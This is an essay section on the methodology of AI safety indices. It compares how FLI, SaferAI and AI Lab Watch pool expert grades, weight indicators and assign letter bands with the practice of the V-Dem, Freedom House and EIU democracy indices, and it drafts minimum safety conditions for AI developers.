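> A company has a safety team of forty people. Its written policy requires the head of the team to approve every new model before launch, but the chief executive can overrule a refusal. In the past two years, the head has refused approval twice. The first time, the company delayed the launch by three weeks and fixed the problem. The second time, the chief executive overruled the refusal, the company launched on schedule, and the board learned of the disagreement a week later.

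A lenient reviewer might give this company a 3 because its policy is strong and worked once, while a stricter one might give it a 2 because the safety team lost when it mattered. The builder can raise the case's score by removing the second refusal, or lower it by making the head's approval advisory.

Leaders at OpenAI can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, so some reviewers may recognise the arrangement in this vignette and grade OpenAI instead of the fictional company. V-Dem's vignettes rarely have this problem, but there are so few frontier AI developers that almost any realistic vignette will remind somebody of one of them. Combining features of several companies helps, as does writing more than one vignette for each boundary. Marquardt and Pemstein also warn that vignettes are expensive and work only if everyone understands them in the same way.

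Vignettes could also show how reviewers score information that a company hasn't disclosed, which FLI leaves to their discretion. If the vignette's last sentence said only that the company had not disclosed what happened after the second refusal, some reviewers would assume the worst and others would ignore the gap. Because the companies are invented, FLI could publish every reviewer's vignette scores without revealing any grade for a real company.

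### Simpler ways to pool the grades

Most of the simpler methods need only a spreadsheet. Here is how four of them would combine the scores of the three reviewers who disagreed about companies P and Q.

| Method | P | Q | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 2.67 | 2.13 | P |
| Median | 2.0 | 2.7 | Q |
| Subtract each reviewer's own average, then average | +0.27 | −0.27 | P |
| Also divide by each reviewer's own spread | −0.33 | +0.33 | Q |

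Using the median stops one extreme reviewer from deciding the result. But the median doesn't reflect how far apart the other grades are, it often produces ties, and it performed poorly in Marquardt and Pemstein's 2021 simulations. It also can't correct for differences in strictness when different reviewers grade different companies.

Centring, which subtracts each reviewer's own average from their grades, removes differences in strictness. If every reviewer grades every company, it can't change the ranking, because it lowers every company's average by the same amount. It is useful when a reviewer doesn't grade every company. Suppose one of seven reviewers usually grades 0.7 lower than the others and has to skip one company because of a conflict of interest. That company's average in the domain rises by 0.1, and its overall score by about 0.017, which is more than the 0.01 gap between Z.ai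 and Alibaba Cloud. The index can correct this by estimating the reviewer's strictness from the eight companies that everyone graded.

Also dividing by each reviewer's spread gives all reviewers equal influence on the ranking. This helps if some reviewers simply tend to give extreme grades, but hurts if they are right that the companies are very different. A reviewer who sees hardly any difference between nine companies would count as much as one who has found serious misconduct. If reviewers also graded vignettes about invented companies, the index could at least check whether the reviewer who gave an A and a D grades those companies as extremely.

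Instead of asking experts for grades, FLI could ask them which of two companies is more careful. Pemstein and colleagues are investigating such comparisons for V-Dem, partly because experts find them easier. Nine companies make only 36 pairs, and the experts would not have to decide what deserves a C. But the resulting ranking would not show whether even the best company is any good, so it could supplement FLI's absolute grades but not replace them.

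Publishing the spread of grades shows readers where a correction might matter, although it doesn't correct the scores. FLI could also recalculate the ranking seven times, leaving out a different reviewer each time, and publish the highest and lowest place that each company reached. It should not publish the seven sets of scores, because anyone could work out each reviewer's grades from them.

Discussion can reveal whether a low grade comes from a strict standard or from a page that the reviewer forgot to read, which none of these methods can do. Reviewers could grade alone, see the anonymous spread of grades, discuss the largest disagreements, and then grade alone again. If the reviewer who gave P an A had noticed an audit that the rest had missed, the discussion could let them take it into account. V-Dem keeps its experts apart because it uses their disagreements to estimate uncertainty.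 An index can keep that information by saving the first set of grades and publishing the spread before and after the discussion.

For a panel like FLI's, this is probably a better use of the reviewers' time than supplying data for V-Dem's full model. FLI could keep the plain average as its official score and use the model with shared thresholds as a check. If the two rankings differ, FLI should find out which reviewer's grades cause the difference and ask that reviewer to explain them.

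## Weighting the indicators and adding them up

After pooling its experts' scores, an index has one number for each company on each indicator or domain, which it must then combine into a total. The invented companies Alder and Birch traded places when the rule for combining scores changed from taking the average to taking the lowest. None of the three democracy indices uses the lowest score alone, but they differ a good deal in compensability, or how far they let a country's strengths make up for its weaknesses.

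### How the democracy indices add up

Freedom House has the simplest rule. It adds up 25 scores of 0 to 4, with up to 40 points for political rights and 60 for civil liberties. It may then subtract up to four points for forced demographic change, a deliberate attempt to alter the ethnic make-up of a territory.

Freedom House gives every question the same weight in a country's total score, so civil liberties counts for more than political rights because it has more questions. When Freedom House decides whether a country is Free, Partly Free or Not Free, however, it weights the two categories equally. Suppose one country gets 40 out of 40 for political rights and 30 out of 60 for civil liberties, while another gets 20 and 50. Both have 70 points in total, but with equal weights the first averages 75% and the second 67%.

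When scores are added up, a country can make up for a point lost on one indicator with a point gained on another. Freedom House limits this for its separate label of "electoral democracy", so a country with rigged elections can't earn the label through a high score for religious freedom. The label requires at least 7 of the 12 points for the electoral process, 20 of the 40 for political rights and 30 of the 60 for civil liberties.

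The EIU averages a country's scores in five categories after making some deductions. According to the EIU's *Democracy Index 2023* (2024), it adds up the answers in each category, converts the sum to a scale from 0 to 10, and then checks four questions it considers critical. These are whether national elections are free and fair, whether voters are safe, whether foreign powers influence the government, and whether the civil service can carry out policy. A country that scores 0 on any of them loses a further point in the relevant category, and one that scores 0.5 on any of the first three loses half a point.

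For example, a country whose elections go from fair to fraudulent loses 0.83 points in the electoral category for the question itself and another point from the deduction, which together lower its overall score by 0.37. The EIU also gives no credit for turnout when elections are unfair, which can lower the overall score by another 0.22. The total drop of 0.59 is about three times the United States' drop in the 2025 edition.

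The categories count equally but contain different numbers of questions, so the questions have unequal weights. Political culture has eight questions and civil liberties has 17, so a culture question is worth 0.25 points of the overall score and a civil liberties question 0.12. A country therefore loses about twice as many points if its people doubt that democracy is good for the economy as it does if the state tortures people. I doubt anyone at the EIU would defend that ratio.

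V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index allows less compensation. Coppedge and colleagues build it from five components, each on a scale from 0 to 1: elected officials (O), clean elections (C), freedom of association (A), suffrage (S) and freedom of expression (E). Half of the index is a weighted average and half is a product:

index = ½ × (O/8 + C/4 + A/4 + S/8 + E/4) + ½ × (O × C × A × S × E)

Elected officials and suffrage get half the weight of the others in the average because a country can score well on them just by meeting formal requirements.

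A country that scores 0.9 on four components and 0.1 on clean elections has a weighted average of 0.70. The product of its scores is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 0.07. Its index is the average of these two numbers, about 0.38.

Most of the drop from 0.70 to 0.38 comes from multiplying numbers below 1, which lowers almost every country's score. A country with 0.70 on all five components has the same weighted average, but its product is 0.17, so its index is 0.43. The extra penalty for terrible elections is the gap between 0.43 and 0.38. The product has a larger effect on how much each reform raises the index. For the unbalanced country, raising clean elections from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.045 to the index, nearly three times as much as raising freedom of expression from 0.9 to 1.

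Coppedge and colleagues use both a sum and a product because they find the arguments for each convincing. The argument for multiplying is that universal suffrage matters little if elections are fraudulent. The argument for adding is that a pure product would hide much of the difference between Switzerland before 1971 and Italy under Mussolini. Swiss women could not vote in national elections, but unlike the Italians, they could protest, organise and read a free press. In practice the choice changes little, because countries that do well on one component tend to do well on the others. The official index correlates at 0.94 to 0.99 with purely additive, purely multiplicative and several other versions.

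V-Dem's other four indices combine the electoral index (P) with one more component (H), such as the checks on government in the Liberal Democracy Index:

index = 0.25 × P^1.585 + 0.25 × H + 0.5 × P^1.585 × H

V-Dem chose the exponent so that a country with 0.5 for electoral democracy and a perfect 1 for the other component, H, gets an overall score of exactly 0.5. Under this formula, the same improvement in H raises the overall score three times as much in a country with a perfect electoral score as in one with an electoral score of zero.

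### Weights in the rankings of AI developers

FLI lets its reviewers decide how to weight the indicators within each domain, then weights the six domains equally. If reviewers weighted all the indicators in a domain equally, each of the four existential safety indicators would make up 4.2% of the total score, and each of the ten information sharing indicators would make up 1.7%.

This freedom lets reviewers ignore an indicator they think is silly, or fail a company over one scandal that a formula would average away, but nobody else knows what weights they used. Suppose two reviewers agree that a company's whistleblowing policy deserves a 3 and its treatment of actual whistleblowers a 1. If one puts three quarters of the weight on the policy and the other puts three quarters on the treatment, their grades will be 2.5 and 1.5, a full grade apart. In an item response model, this gap would appear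 as strictness or unreliability, although the reviewers disagree about what matters. FLI acknowledges a tension between expert discretion and consistency. It could ask reviewers to write down rough weights next to their grades, then publish the average weights without revealing anyone's grades.

By contrast, in SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) weight each of their 65 criteria by how important they think it is, and publish the weights. The four headings (risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and risk governance) count for a quarter each. Some criteria cover two good ways to reach the same goal, and a company gets the higher of the two scores, so strong outside evaluation can fully make up for weak internal evaluation.

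A criterion's share of the total score is its own weight multiplied by the weights of the levels above it. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025), a score sheet with the same kind of criteria, covers a heading worth 25% of the total. It gives 40% of that heading to known risks and half of that 40% to covering the risks in the literature, so this last criterion makes up 25% × 40% × 50%, or 5%, of the total. The expertise of outsiders who search for unknown risks gets 25% × 20% × 30% × 33%, or about 0.5%. A companion sheet, the institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), gives about 2.3% to stating in words how much risk the company will accept. Someone who thinks unknown risks are the most dangerous would find these weights badly wrong, but could see and change them.

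Because SaferAI publishes its scores under each heading, anyone can test the weights.

| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | 20% |

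Anthropic's first place depends on how much weight governance gets. If governance counted for less than about 19% instead of 25%, with the other three headings sharing the rest equally, OpenAI would lead. Without governance, G42 would fall from third to fifth. Google DeepMind would overtake Meta if risk treatment counted for more than about 34%. There is no obvious reason to prefer 25% to 19% for governance, so it would be safer to call Anthropic and OpenAI joint leaders on their frameworks.

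On AI Lab Watch (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman weights each category by how much it matters for safety and how much its criteria reveal. Risk assessment gets 27%, preventing AI systems from scheming against their developers 21%, and sharing information only 8%. He calls the weights "largely judgment calls" and says he endorses the words more than the numbers. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he says he doesn't feel great about the numbers but thinks they are much better than nothing, which seems right to me. He stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, so its scores are out of date, but they still illustrate the effect of weighting well.

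### Asking experts for weights

A panel of experts can also set the weights. The OECD handbook describes a method called budget allocation, in which each expert divides, say, 100 points among the indicators, and each indicator's weight is the average of the points it receives. This is quick and easy to explain. But the handbook recommends it for at most 10 to 12 indicators, so FLI could use it for its six domains but not for all 37 indicators at once. The handbook also warns that experts may give points for urgency rather than importance. An expert who has just seen six companies fail existential safety might give that domain half the points out of alarm. It would be better to collect the weights before anyone sees the grades, which also stops people from choosing weights that help a particular company.

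Paired comparisons are easier for each expert to answer but take longer. In the best-known version, the analytic hierarchy process, an expert says how many times as important one item is as another. Suppose an expert considers testing three times as important as governance, and governance twice as important as information sharing. To be consistent, the expert should then call testing six times as important as information sharing. If the expert says four times instead, the method calculates compromise weights of about 62% for testing, 24% for governance and 14% for information sharing, and measures how inconsistent the answers were. Very inconsistent answers may mean that the expert didn't understand the question.

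Six domains make 15 pairs to compare, but 37 indicators make 666. Comparing indicators only within their own domain, and then the domains with one another, reduces the total to 129, which is still a lot of work for a busy professor.

Experts can use either method over several rounds, reading one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. This can reveal that two people disagreed about the weight of "governance" only because one thought it included whistleblowing. It can also produce false agreement if people with unusual views get tired of defending them.

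Existing surveys can help a little. For *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 answered. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks.) The experts rated 50 statements about what AI companies should do, and the average response to each was agreement. For five practices, including tests for dangerous abilities and outside audits of models, 98% agreed.

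Such high agreement is good evidence that these practices belong in an index, but it is nearly useless for weighting them. Experts in the survey judged whether companies should do each thing, so they could say yes to all 50 without ranking them. Weighting requires comparisons, such as whether an outside audit should count for more than a bug bounty.

Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, came closer to this. They asked 76 experts, in fields from critical infrastructure to biological weapons, about 27 measures and had them choose their preferred combinations. Three measures stood out: reporting incidents and sharing security information, outside audits before release, and risk assessments before release. More than 60% of the experts considered each of them effective in all four areas of risk in the survey, and more than 40%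 included them in their preferred combinations. Uuk works for FLI, so these results are not fully independent support for its index. They also suggest that incident reporting should count for far more than the 1.7% of FLI's total it would get if reviewers weighted the indicators in a domain equally. Endorsing the superintelligence statement would get the same 1.7%.

### A weight is not the same as influence

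Even carefully chosen weights may not give each indicator the intended influence on the ranking. If every company gets the same score on an indicator, that indicator can't affect the ranking, whatever its weight. Indicators have more influence than their weights suggest if their scores vary a lot between companies or rise and fall with those of many other indicators.

*Ratings and Rankings: Voodoo or Science?* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2013) examined six composite indices, including the UN's Human Development Index and two university rankings, and measured how much of the variation in the final score each component could explain. In many cases this differed greatly from the component's stated importance. Often no set of weights could have given the components their intended importance, because they were too closely correlated.

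AI Lab Watch's scores from July 2025 show the same problem. In this table, a category's "share of the spread" is the share of the variance in the seven companies' total scores that comes from that category, including variance due to its correlation with the other categories.

| Category | Stated weight | Range of scores | Share of the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 0–44% | 47% |
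| Preventing scheming | 21% | 2–8% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 0–68% | 31% |
| Preventing misuse | 12% | 0–12% | 5% |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 0–5% | 2% |
| Sharing information about risks | 8% | 0–35% | 8% |
| Planning | 6% | 0–26% | 4% |

Preventing scheming has the second-highest weight but almost no influence on the ranking, because every company scored badly on it. Safety research has two thirds of that weight but more than ten times the influence. Anthropic leads OpenAI by ten points, and more than four of those come from safety research. A reader who looked only at the weights would overestimate how much the ranking reflects which companies are best prepared for scheming AI.

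Such a category is still worth keeping because it shows a gap across the industry. To affect the companies' ranking, however, it needs criteria that distinguish weak efforts from very weak ones, and raising its weight is a poor substitute for them.

FLI has a milder version of the problem. Because most companies got an F for existential safety, that domain accounts for only about 11% of the spread in the letter grades, although it has the same 17% weight as every other domain.

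### Why the data can't supply the weights

Statisticians can also derive weights from the scores themselves. V-Dem does this at a lower level of its indices, where it uses Bayesian factor analysis to combine related indicators into components. This method gives more weight to indicators that reflect what the whole group has in common. V-Dem estimates these weights from scores for well over a hundred countries over many decades.

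With nine companies, the patterns would mostly be noise. Two unrelated indicators would show a correlation above 0.67 or below -0.67 about 5% of the time. FLI's 37 indicators make 666 pairs, so about 33 would look strongly related by chance. A common rule of thumb is to have at least five or ten cases per indicator, which would mean hundreds of frontier AI developers.

More data wouldn't fully solve this. The OECD handbook points out that weights based on correlation correct for overlap between indicators but don't measure their importance. If careful companies all had good privacy policies, this method could give privacy a high weight even if those policies did nothing to prevent disasters.

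There is too little data to choose the weights that best predict real harm. A regression with six domains and nine companies would leave only two degrees of freedom, and the worst harms haven't happened. Another method, which the handbook calls "benefit of the doubt", gives each company the weights most favorable to it. On FLI's letter grades, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would tie with Anthropic for first place by putting all their weight on risk assessment. The method may be a tactful way to rank countries that object to being ranked, but it is a bad way to find out which AI developer is careful.

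### Recomputing the AI Safety Index

These are the grades from FLI's July 2026 edition, with the overall score that FLI calculated.

| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | 2.01 |
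| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | 0.87 |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | 0.33 |

Anyone can turn the letters back into numbers (a B is 3.0, a B- 2.7, a C+ 2.3 and so on, down to 0 for an F) and combine them by a different rule. The next table shows the results under four rules. The first is FLI's own, the second leaves out current harms, and the third weights each domain by its number of indicators. The fourth is the geometric mean, which multiplies the six grades and takes the sixth root.

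| Company | Equal domains | Without current harms | By number of indicators | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.55 | 2.52 | 2.68 | 2.45 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.12 | 2.19 | 2.05 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.95 | 1.94 | 2.10 | 1.87 |
| Meta | 1.05 | 1.12 | 1.06 | 0 |
| Z.ai | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0 |
| xAI | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0 |
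| Mistral | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0 |

The first column is lower than FLI's scores for every company and puts Alibaba Cloud ahead of Z.ai, because FLI averages the exact domain scores, which the letter grades don't show. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* gives OpenAI's exact score in risk assessment as 2.54, but the grade is a C+, worth only 2.3, so FLI seems to round down. An F can also stand for more than zero. Mistral's overall score of 0.33 means its six domain scores add up to about 2. Its D- can account for at most 1 of that, so its five Fs must average about 0.2 or more.

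No set of weights can reverse the order of the top four developers based on letter grades, although some would produce ties. Anthropic's grade is at least as good as OpenAI's in each of the six domains, OpenAI's is at least as good as Google DeepMind's, and Google DeepMind's is better than Meta's in all six.

The exact scores leave a little more room, since FLI puts OpenAI ahead of Anthropic in risk assessment. If FLI rounds down, Anthropic has at least 2.3 there, so OpenAI leads by at most 0.24. In the other five domains, it trails by about 0.5 on average. Risk assessment would therefore have to count for at least two thirds of the total before OpenAI came first. Hardly anyone would defend such a weight, so Anthropic's lead in this index doesn't depend on how FLI weighted the domains. (It may still depend on the choice of indicators and reviewers.)

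The weights matter much more lower in the ranking. Without current harms, xAI rises from seventh to fifth, ahead of Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai. This would probably hold with the exact scores, but it isn't certain, because xAI's average over the other five domains could be anywhere from 0.64 to 0.78 and Z.ai's from 0.66 to 0.72. Giving current harms more weight would help Alibaba Cloud, which would overtake Meta on the letters if the domain counted for more than about 39%. The choice of weight depends on values, since people who worry mostly about extinction would give current harms less weight than people who worry mostly about children using chatbots.

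FLI could make such checks much easier by printing the exact domain scores next to the letter grades in its report. Its website could also let readers set their own weights, so they could see which places in the ranking depend on the choice of weights.

### Should good work in one domain make up for bad work in another?

In FLI's average, a B+ for information sharing can offset a D+ for existential safety. This gives companies a reason to improve wherever it is easiest, and publishing a document is usually easier than working out how to control a superhuman AI. Anthropic's average would rise by 0.12 if it raised its existential safety grade from D+ to C, and by the same amount if it raised its information sharing grade from B+ to A.

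The geometric mean makes weak domains count for more. The OECD handbook compares a country that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 with one that scores 6, 6, 6 and 6. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but their geometric means are 2.1 and 6. For Anthropic, the improvement in existential safety would add 0.18 to the geometric mean, while the improvement in information sharing would add only 0.08.

However, six of the nine companies have a geometric mean of zero because of their F in existential safety. Meta does better than Mistral in every other domain, but this rule gives them the same score. Companies with a zero also gain nothing from improving in any other domain. Using the exact scores would help only if they were above zero, and then small differences among Fs would have a large effect. A reviewer who raised a score from 0.1 to 0.2 would double one of the numbers in the product.

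Copying V-Dem's formula wouldn't work well either. A C is halfway up a scale from 0 to 4, so a company with a C in all six domains would score 0.5 in each, and the product of those scores is only 0.016. The multiplied half of the index would add almost nothing for any real company, and the result would be roughly half the plain average.

Many of the low grades reflect a lack of published evidence, so a rule that severely penalizes the weakest domain may penalize secrecy more than carelessness. V-Dem has this problem to a much smaller degree. Such a rule also increases the effect of a single mistake, such as FLI's staff failing to find a policy.

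But I don't think full compensation is right for safety. A company that hasn't tested its models for dangerous abilities shouldn't make up for it with good watermarks. Capping the average would address this more gently than multiplying the domain scores. For example, FLI could keep its average but cap each company's overall score at one full grade (1.0) above its worst domain. Based on the letter grades, Anthropic would drop from 2.55 to 2.3 and Meta from 1.05 to 1.0. The other seven scores and the ranking wouldn't change. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI would shrink from 0.45 to 0.20, and Anthropic could regain the lost points only by improving on existential safety.

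## Turning scores into bands and grades

Most people who hear about an index remember a band, such as Partly Free or C+, and never see the score behind it. The index's builder has to decide where each band begins. Wherever the lines fall, some countries or companies with nearly equal scores will end up in different bands.

### Freedom House's two ratings

Freedom House first converts a country's political rights and civil liberties scores into separate ratings from 1 (best) to 7 (worst), using tables in *Freedom in the World 2016*. It then bases the country's status on these ratings rather than on its 100-point total.

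| Rating | Political rights (out of 40) | Civil liberties (out of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36–40 | 53–60 |
| 2 | 30–35 | 44–52 |
| 3 | 24–29 | 35–43 |
| 4 | 18–23 | 26–34 |
| 5 | 12–17 | 17–25 |
| 6 | 6–11 | 8–16 |
| 7 | 5 or less | 7 or less |

It then averages the two ratings. A country is Free with an average of 1.0 to 2.5, Partly Free with 3.0 to 5.0 and Not Free with 5.5 to 7.0. Freedom House stopped presenting the ratings in its 2020 edition but says the formula is the same. The 2016 tables give the right status for every country and territory in its current list, *Countries and Territories*.

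Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2025* (2025), for example, gave Bolivia 26 points for political rights and 39 for civil liberties. Both scores convert to a rating of 3, so the average was 3.0 and Bolivia was Partly Free. The opposition then won a general election and took power peacefully, and the 2026 edition raised the political rights score to 30, the minimum for a rating of 2. That brought the average to 2.5 and made Bolivia Free.

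The country would also have stayed Partly Free if it had gained the same four points for civil liberties, because a civil liberties score of 43 still converts to a rating of 3. Freedom House divides the 40 points for political rights and the 60 points for civil liberties into seven ratings each, so a point for political rights affects the rating about one and a half times as much.

As a result, countries with the same total can have different statuses. Albania and Bolivia both have 69 points, but Bolivia is Free while Albania is Partly Free because it has only 28 for political rights. Lesotho is Free with 67. Guinea-Bissau and Thailand both have 33 points, but Guinea-Bissau is Partly Free and Thailand is Not Free. Guinea-Bissau kept its status even though it lost eight points in 2025, the largest fall in the world.

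Freedom House gives the separate label of electoral democracy only to countries that reach each of the three minimum scores, so a high score in one area can't make up for a low score in another. (It added the minimum for civil liberties in 2018.) Benin has 42 points for civil liberties but doesn't get the label, because it has 19 for political rights and needs 20. Democracy Without Borders, a campaigning organisation, reports that 106 of the 195 countries have the label. Only 88 countries are Free, so at least 18 of the 106 must be Partly Free.

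### The EIU's cut-offs

The EIU assigns countries to bands directly from their total scores. According to The Common Sense's *Global Democracy Slide Pauses in 2025* (2026), countries scoring above 8 are full democracies, those between 6 and 8 are flawed democracies, those between 4 and 6 are hybrid regimes, and those below 4 are authoritarian regimes.

France scored 7.99 for 2024, according to Outside the Beltway's *Global Democracy at Two-Decade Low*, which made it a flawed democracy. For 2025 it moved back up to full democracy, although it stayed in 26th place. The EIU says France is on the cusp of the two bands and has moved back and forth over the years. The United States lost 0.2 points for 2025, falling to 7.65, but stayed in its band. Someone who followed only the bands would have seen France's change but missed the US decline.

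The EIU itself relies on the bands more than it should. Seven countries changed band in 2025, and five of them, including France, moved up. The EIU presents this as a sign that the long decline of democracy has ended.

### V-Dem's doubtful cases

V-Dem's Regimes of the World classification sorts countries into four types, using conditions as well as cut-offs. In a closed autocracy, citizens can't choose either the chief executive or the legislature in multiparty elections, according to Our World in Data's *The ‘Regimes of the World’ data*. An electoral autocracy holds such elections, but they fall short of democratic standards. An electoral democracy must score above 2 out of 4 for free and fair elections, the same for real multiparty competition, and above 0.5 on the Electoral Democracy Index. A liberal democracy must also score above 0.8 for its liberal component and above 3 out of 4 for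 each of transparent law enforcement, access to justice for men, and access to justice for women.

*Regimes of the World (RoW)* (2018), which proposed the scheme, classifies regimes by practice instead of law because most modern regimes formally hold multiparty elections, including many where the elections are only for show.

V-Dem's scores come with uncertainty intervals, and a second version of the classification uses them. A country is a "closed autocracy, upper bound" if it falls in the lowest type but the intervals for its multiparty elections overlap the level of electoral autocracies. QoG, a research institute in Gothenburg that redistributes the data, gives this definition in *Regimes of the world with ambiguous cases*. Each type also has a lower-bound and an upper-bound version, except that the worst type has no lower bound and the best has no upper bound. WeSISpedia's *Regimes of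 the world index (10 categories)* lists the resulting ten categories.

If the EIU had done the same, France would probably have gone from "flawed democracy, upper bound" to "full democracy, lower bound", and the change would have drawn little attention. The extra labels would help with Albania too. V-Dem's 2026 report moved it from electoral democracy to electoral autocracy, according to Democracy Without Borders, in the same year that Freedom House raised its score. With only four types, a reader can't tell whether Albania fell a long way or slipped just below a cutoff.

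### How OpenAI lost its plus

FLI doesn't explain which letter it gives to a score that falls between two letter values, but it is fairly safe to infer from the published grades that it rounds down to the highest letter whose value does not exceed the score. A C+ is worth 2.3 and a B- 2.7, so anything from 2.3 up to just under 2.7 is a C+. This rule fits all 24 overall grades in the last three editions, *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), while rounding to the nearest letter would get 13 of them wrong.

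Between December 2025 and July 2026, OpenAI's score fell from 2.31 to 2.28 and its grade fell from C+ to C. Google DeepMind's score fell more than twice as much, from 2.08 to 2.01, but its grade stayed at C. Alibaba Cloud's score fell by 0.11 and its grade stayed at D-. In a domain graded by four reviewers, a B instead of a C+ from one of them would have raised OpenAI's overall score by 0.03 and kept its grade at C+.

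FLI's July report gives OpenAI a C with a downward arrow in the tables but a C+ in the text on the overall rankings. The C+ may be left over from December. Rounding to the nearest letter can't explain it, because that would give Anthropic a B-, and the sentence that gives OpenAI a C+ also gives Anthropic a C+.

| Company | Score, July 2026 | Rounded down, as FLI seems to do | Nearest letter |
|---|---|---|---|
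| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

If FLI rounded scores to the nearest letter grade instead of rounding down, one company would fail, not three, and that company, Mistral, would miss a pass by only 0.02. FLI's finding that no company scored above a C+ would also no longer hold. Rounding down is a reasonable rule, since an exam candidate with 49% doesn't pass when the pass mark is 50%. But FLI should state the rule, because two of the report's most quotable results depend on it.

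### Three ways to band a developer

The simplest design, which FLI and the EIU use, sets cut-offs on a total score. Anyone can check it, and it works for any number of companies. But it keeps every flaw in the total, and it gives different grades to companies with nearly equal scores on either side of a cut-off.

A second design sets minimum conditions and requires a company to meet all of them, as Freedom House does for electoral democracies. A company then can't make up for failing one condition by doing well on others, and a company that fails knows what to fix. However, a single factual error can change the result, so companies should be able to contest each finding before publication. Minimum conditions also give a company no reason to do more once it has met them.

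The third design gives a band only if the company's whole uncertainty interval lies inside it. Outsiders can't calculate FLI's intervals because the individual grades are secret. If each score could be off by 0.15 in either direction, only DeepSeek and Mistral would get a single letter, an F each. The other seven intervals would all cross a boundary because FLI's 13-step scale is too fine for a panel of seven, with most grades only 0.3 or 0.4 wide.

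If the grades had no pluses or minuses and the boundaries were at 2.7, 1.7 and 0.7, seven of the nine companies would get a firm letter. OpenAI and Google DeepMind would get a C, Meta, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D, and DeepSeek and Mistral an F. Anthropic would get "B or C" and xAI "D or F". OpenAI would also have had a C in December, so the 0.03 fall in its score would not have changed its grade.

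If the interval also reflects undisclosed information, a company that discloses little gets a wide interval and may avoid a low band under this design. This problem matters more for companies than for countries. The index can prevent it by giving such a company the band at the low end of its interval.

FLI could combine the designs by publishing whole-letter grades, marking doubtful cases, and adding a separate label for companies that meet a set of minimum conditions. Freedom House has long published a similar pair of labels side by side.

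### A draft set of minimum conditions

The conditions should cover what every developer can do before every launch, and outsiders should be able to check them. Here is a possible set, applied to a company's most capable public model:

1. The company has published a safety framework that states which test results would make it delay or stop a release.
2. By release day, it published its own tests of whether the model can help with biological or chemical weapons, attack computer systems or escape human control.
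3. An independent organisation had at least ten working days before release to test a version of the model without its trained refusals.
4. A named person or body can stop a release, and the chief executive can't overrule the decision.
5. The company has published its whistleblowing policy and has not, in the past two years, punished or threatened anyone for raising a safety concern.

Protection of model weights is missing, as it is from the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) indicators. Human uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people cause harm, are also missing. FLI found that no company had run one on its current flagship model, and one reviewer called this a serious gap. But these trials take time and require recruiting participants, so they suit a higher standard better than a minimum.

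On FLI's evidence, no company would pass. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral have no safety framework. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have not published a whistleblowing policy. OpenAI has published one, but its leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group. Anthropic comes closest, but it fails the first condition because it has replaced its promise to pause with a promise to consider pausing, depending partly on what competitors do.

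Anthropic might pass if the first condition required only stronger safeguards at a threshold, not a delay. It would still need to show that its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the framework, can stop a launch against the chief executive's wishes. The index should fix and publish its conditions before it collects the evidence, because conditions reworded after its builders see who fails no longer set a standard. It should also show which conditions each company meets, because nine identical failures would hide the large difference between Anthropic and Mistral.

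### When everybody fails

FLI grades against absolute standards, so all nine companies could fail or all could get an A. If it graded them on a curve instead, Anthropic would probably get an A and use it in its marketing. One of FLI's reviewers already complains of companies "pushing their product as safer than alternatives" when the differences on the largest risks are marginal.

A company's or country's relative position can also change when its own score doesn't. Germany and Switzerland each fell three places in the EIU's 2025 ranking with unchanged scores, because other countries improved. More seriously, relative grades can't show that a whole field is getting worse. Freedom House reports that, of the countries that were Partly Free in 2005, 19 have since dropped to Not Free and stayed there, while nine have risen to Free. If it had always rated the top 40% of countries Free, its categories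 would not have shown that decline. Relative grades would also hide a decline if all the leading AI developers weakened their pledges at once, as FLI says four of them have.

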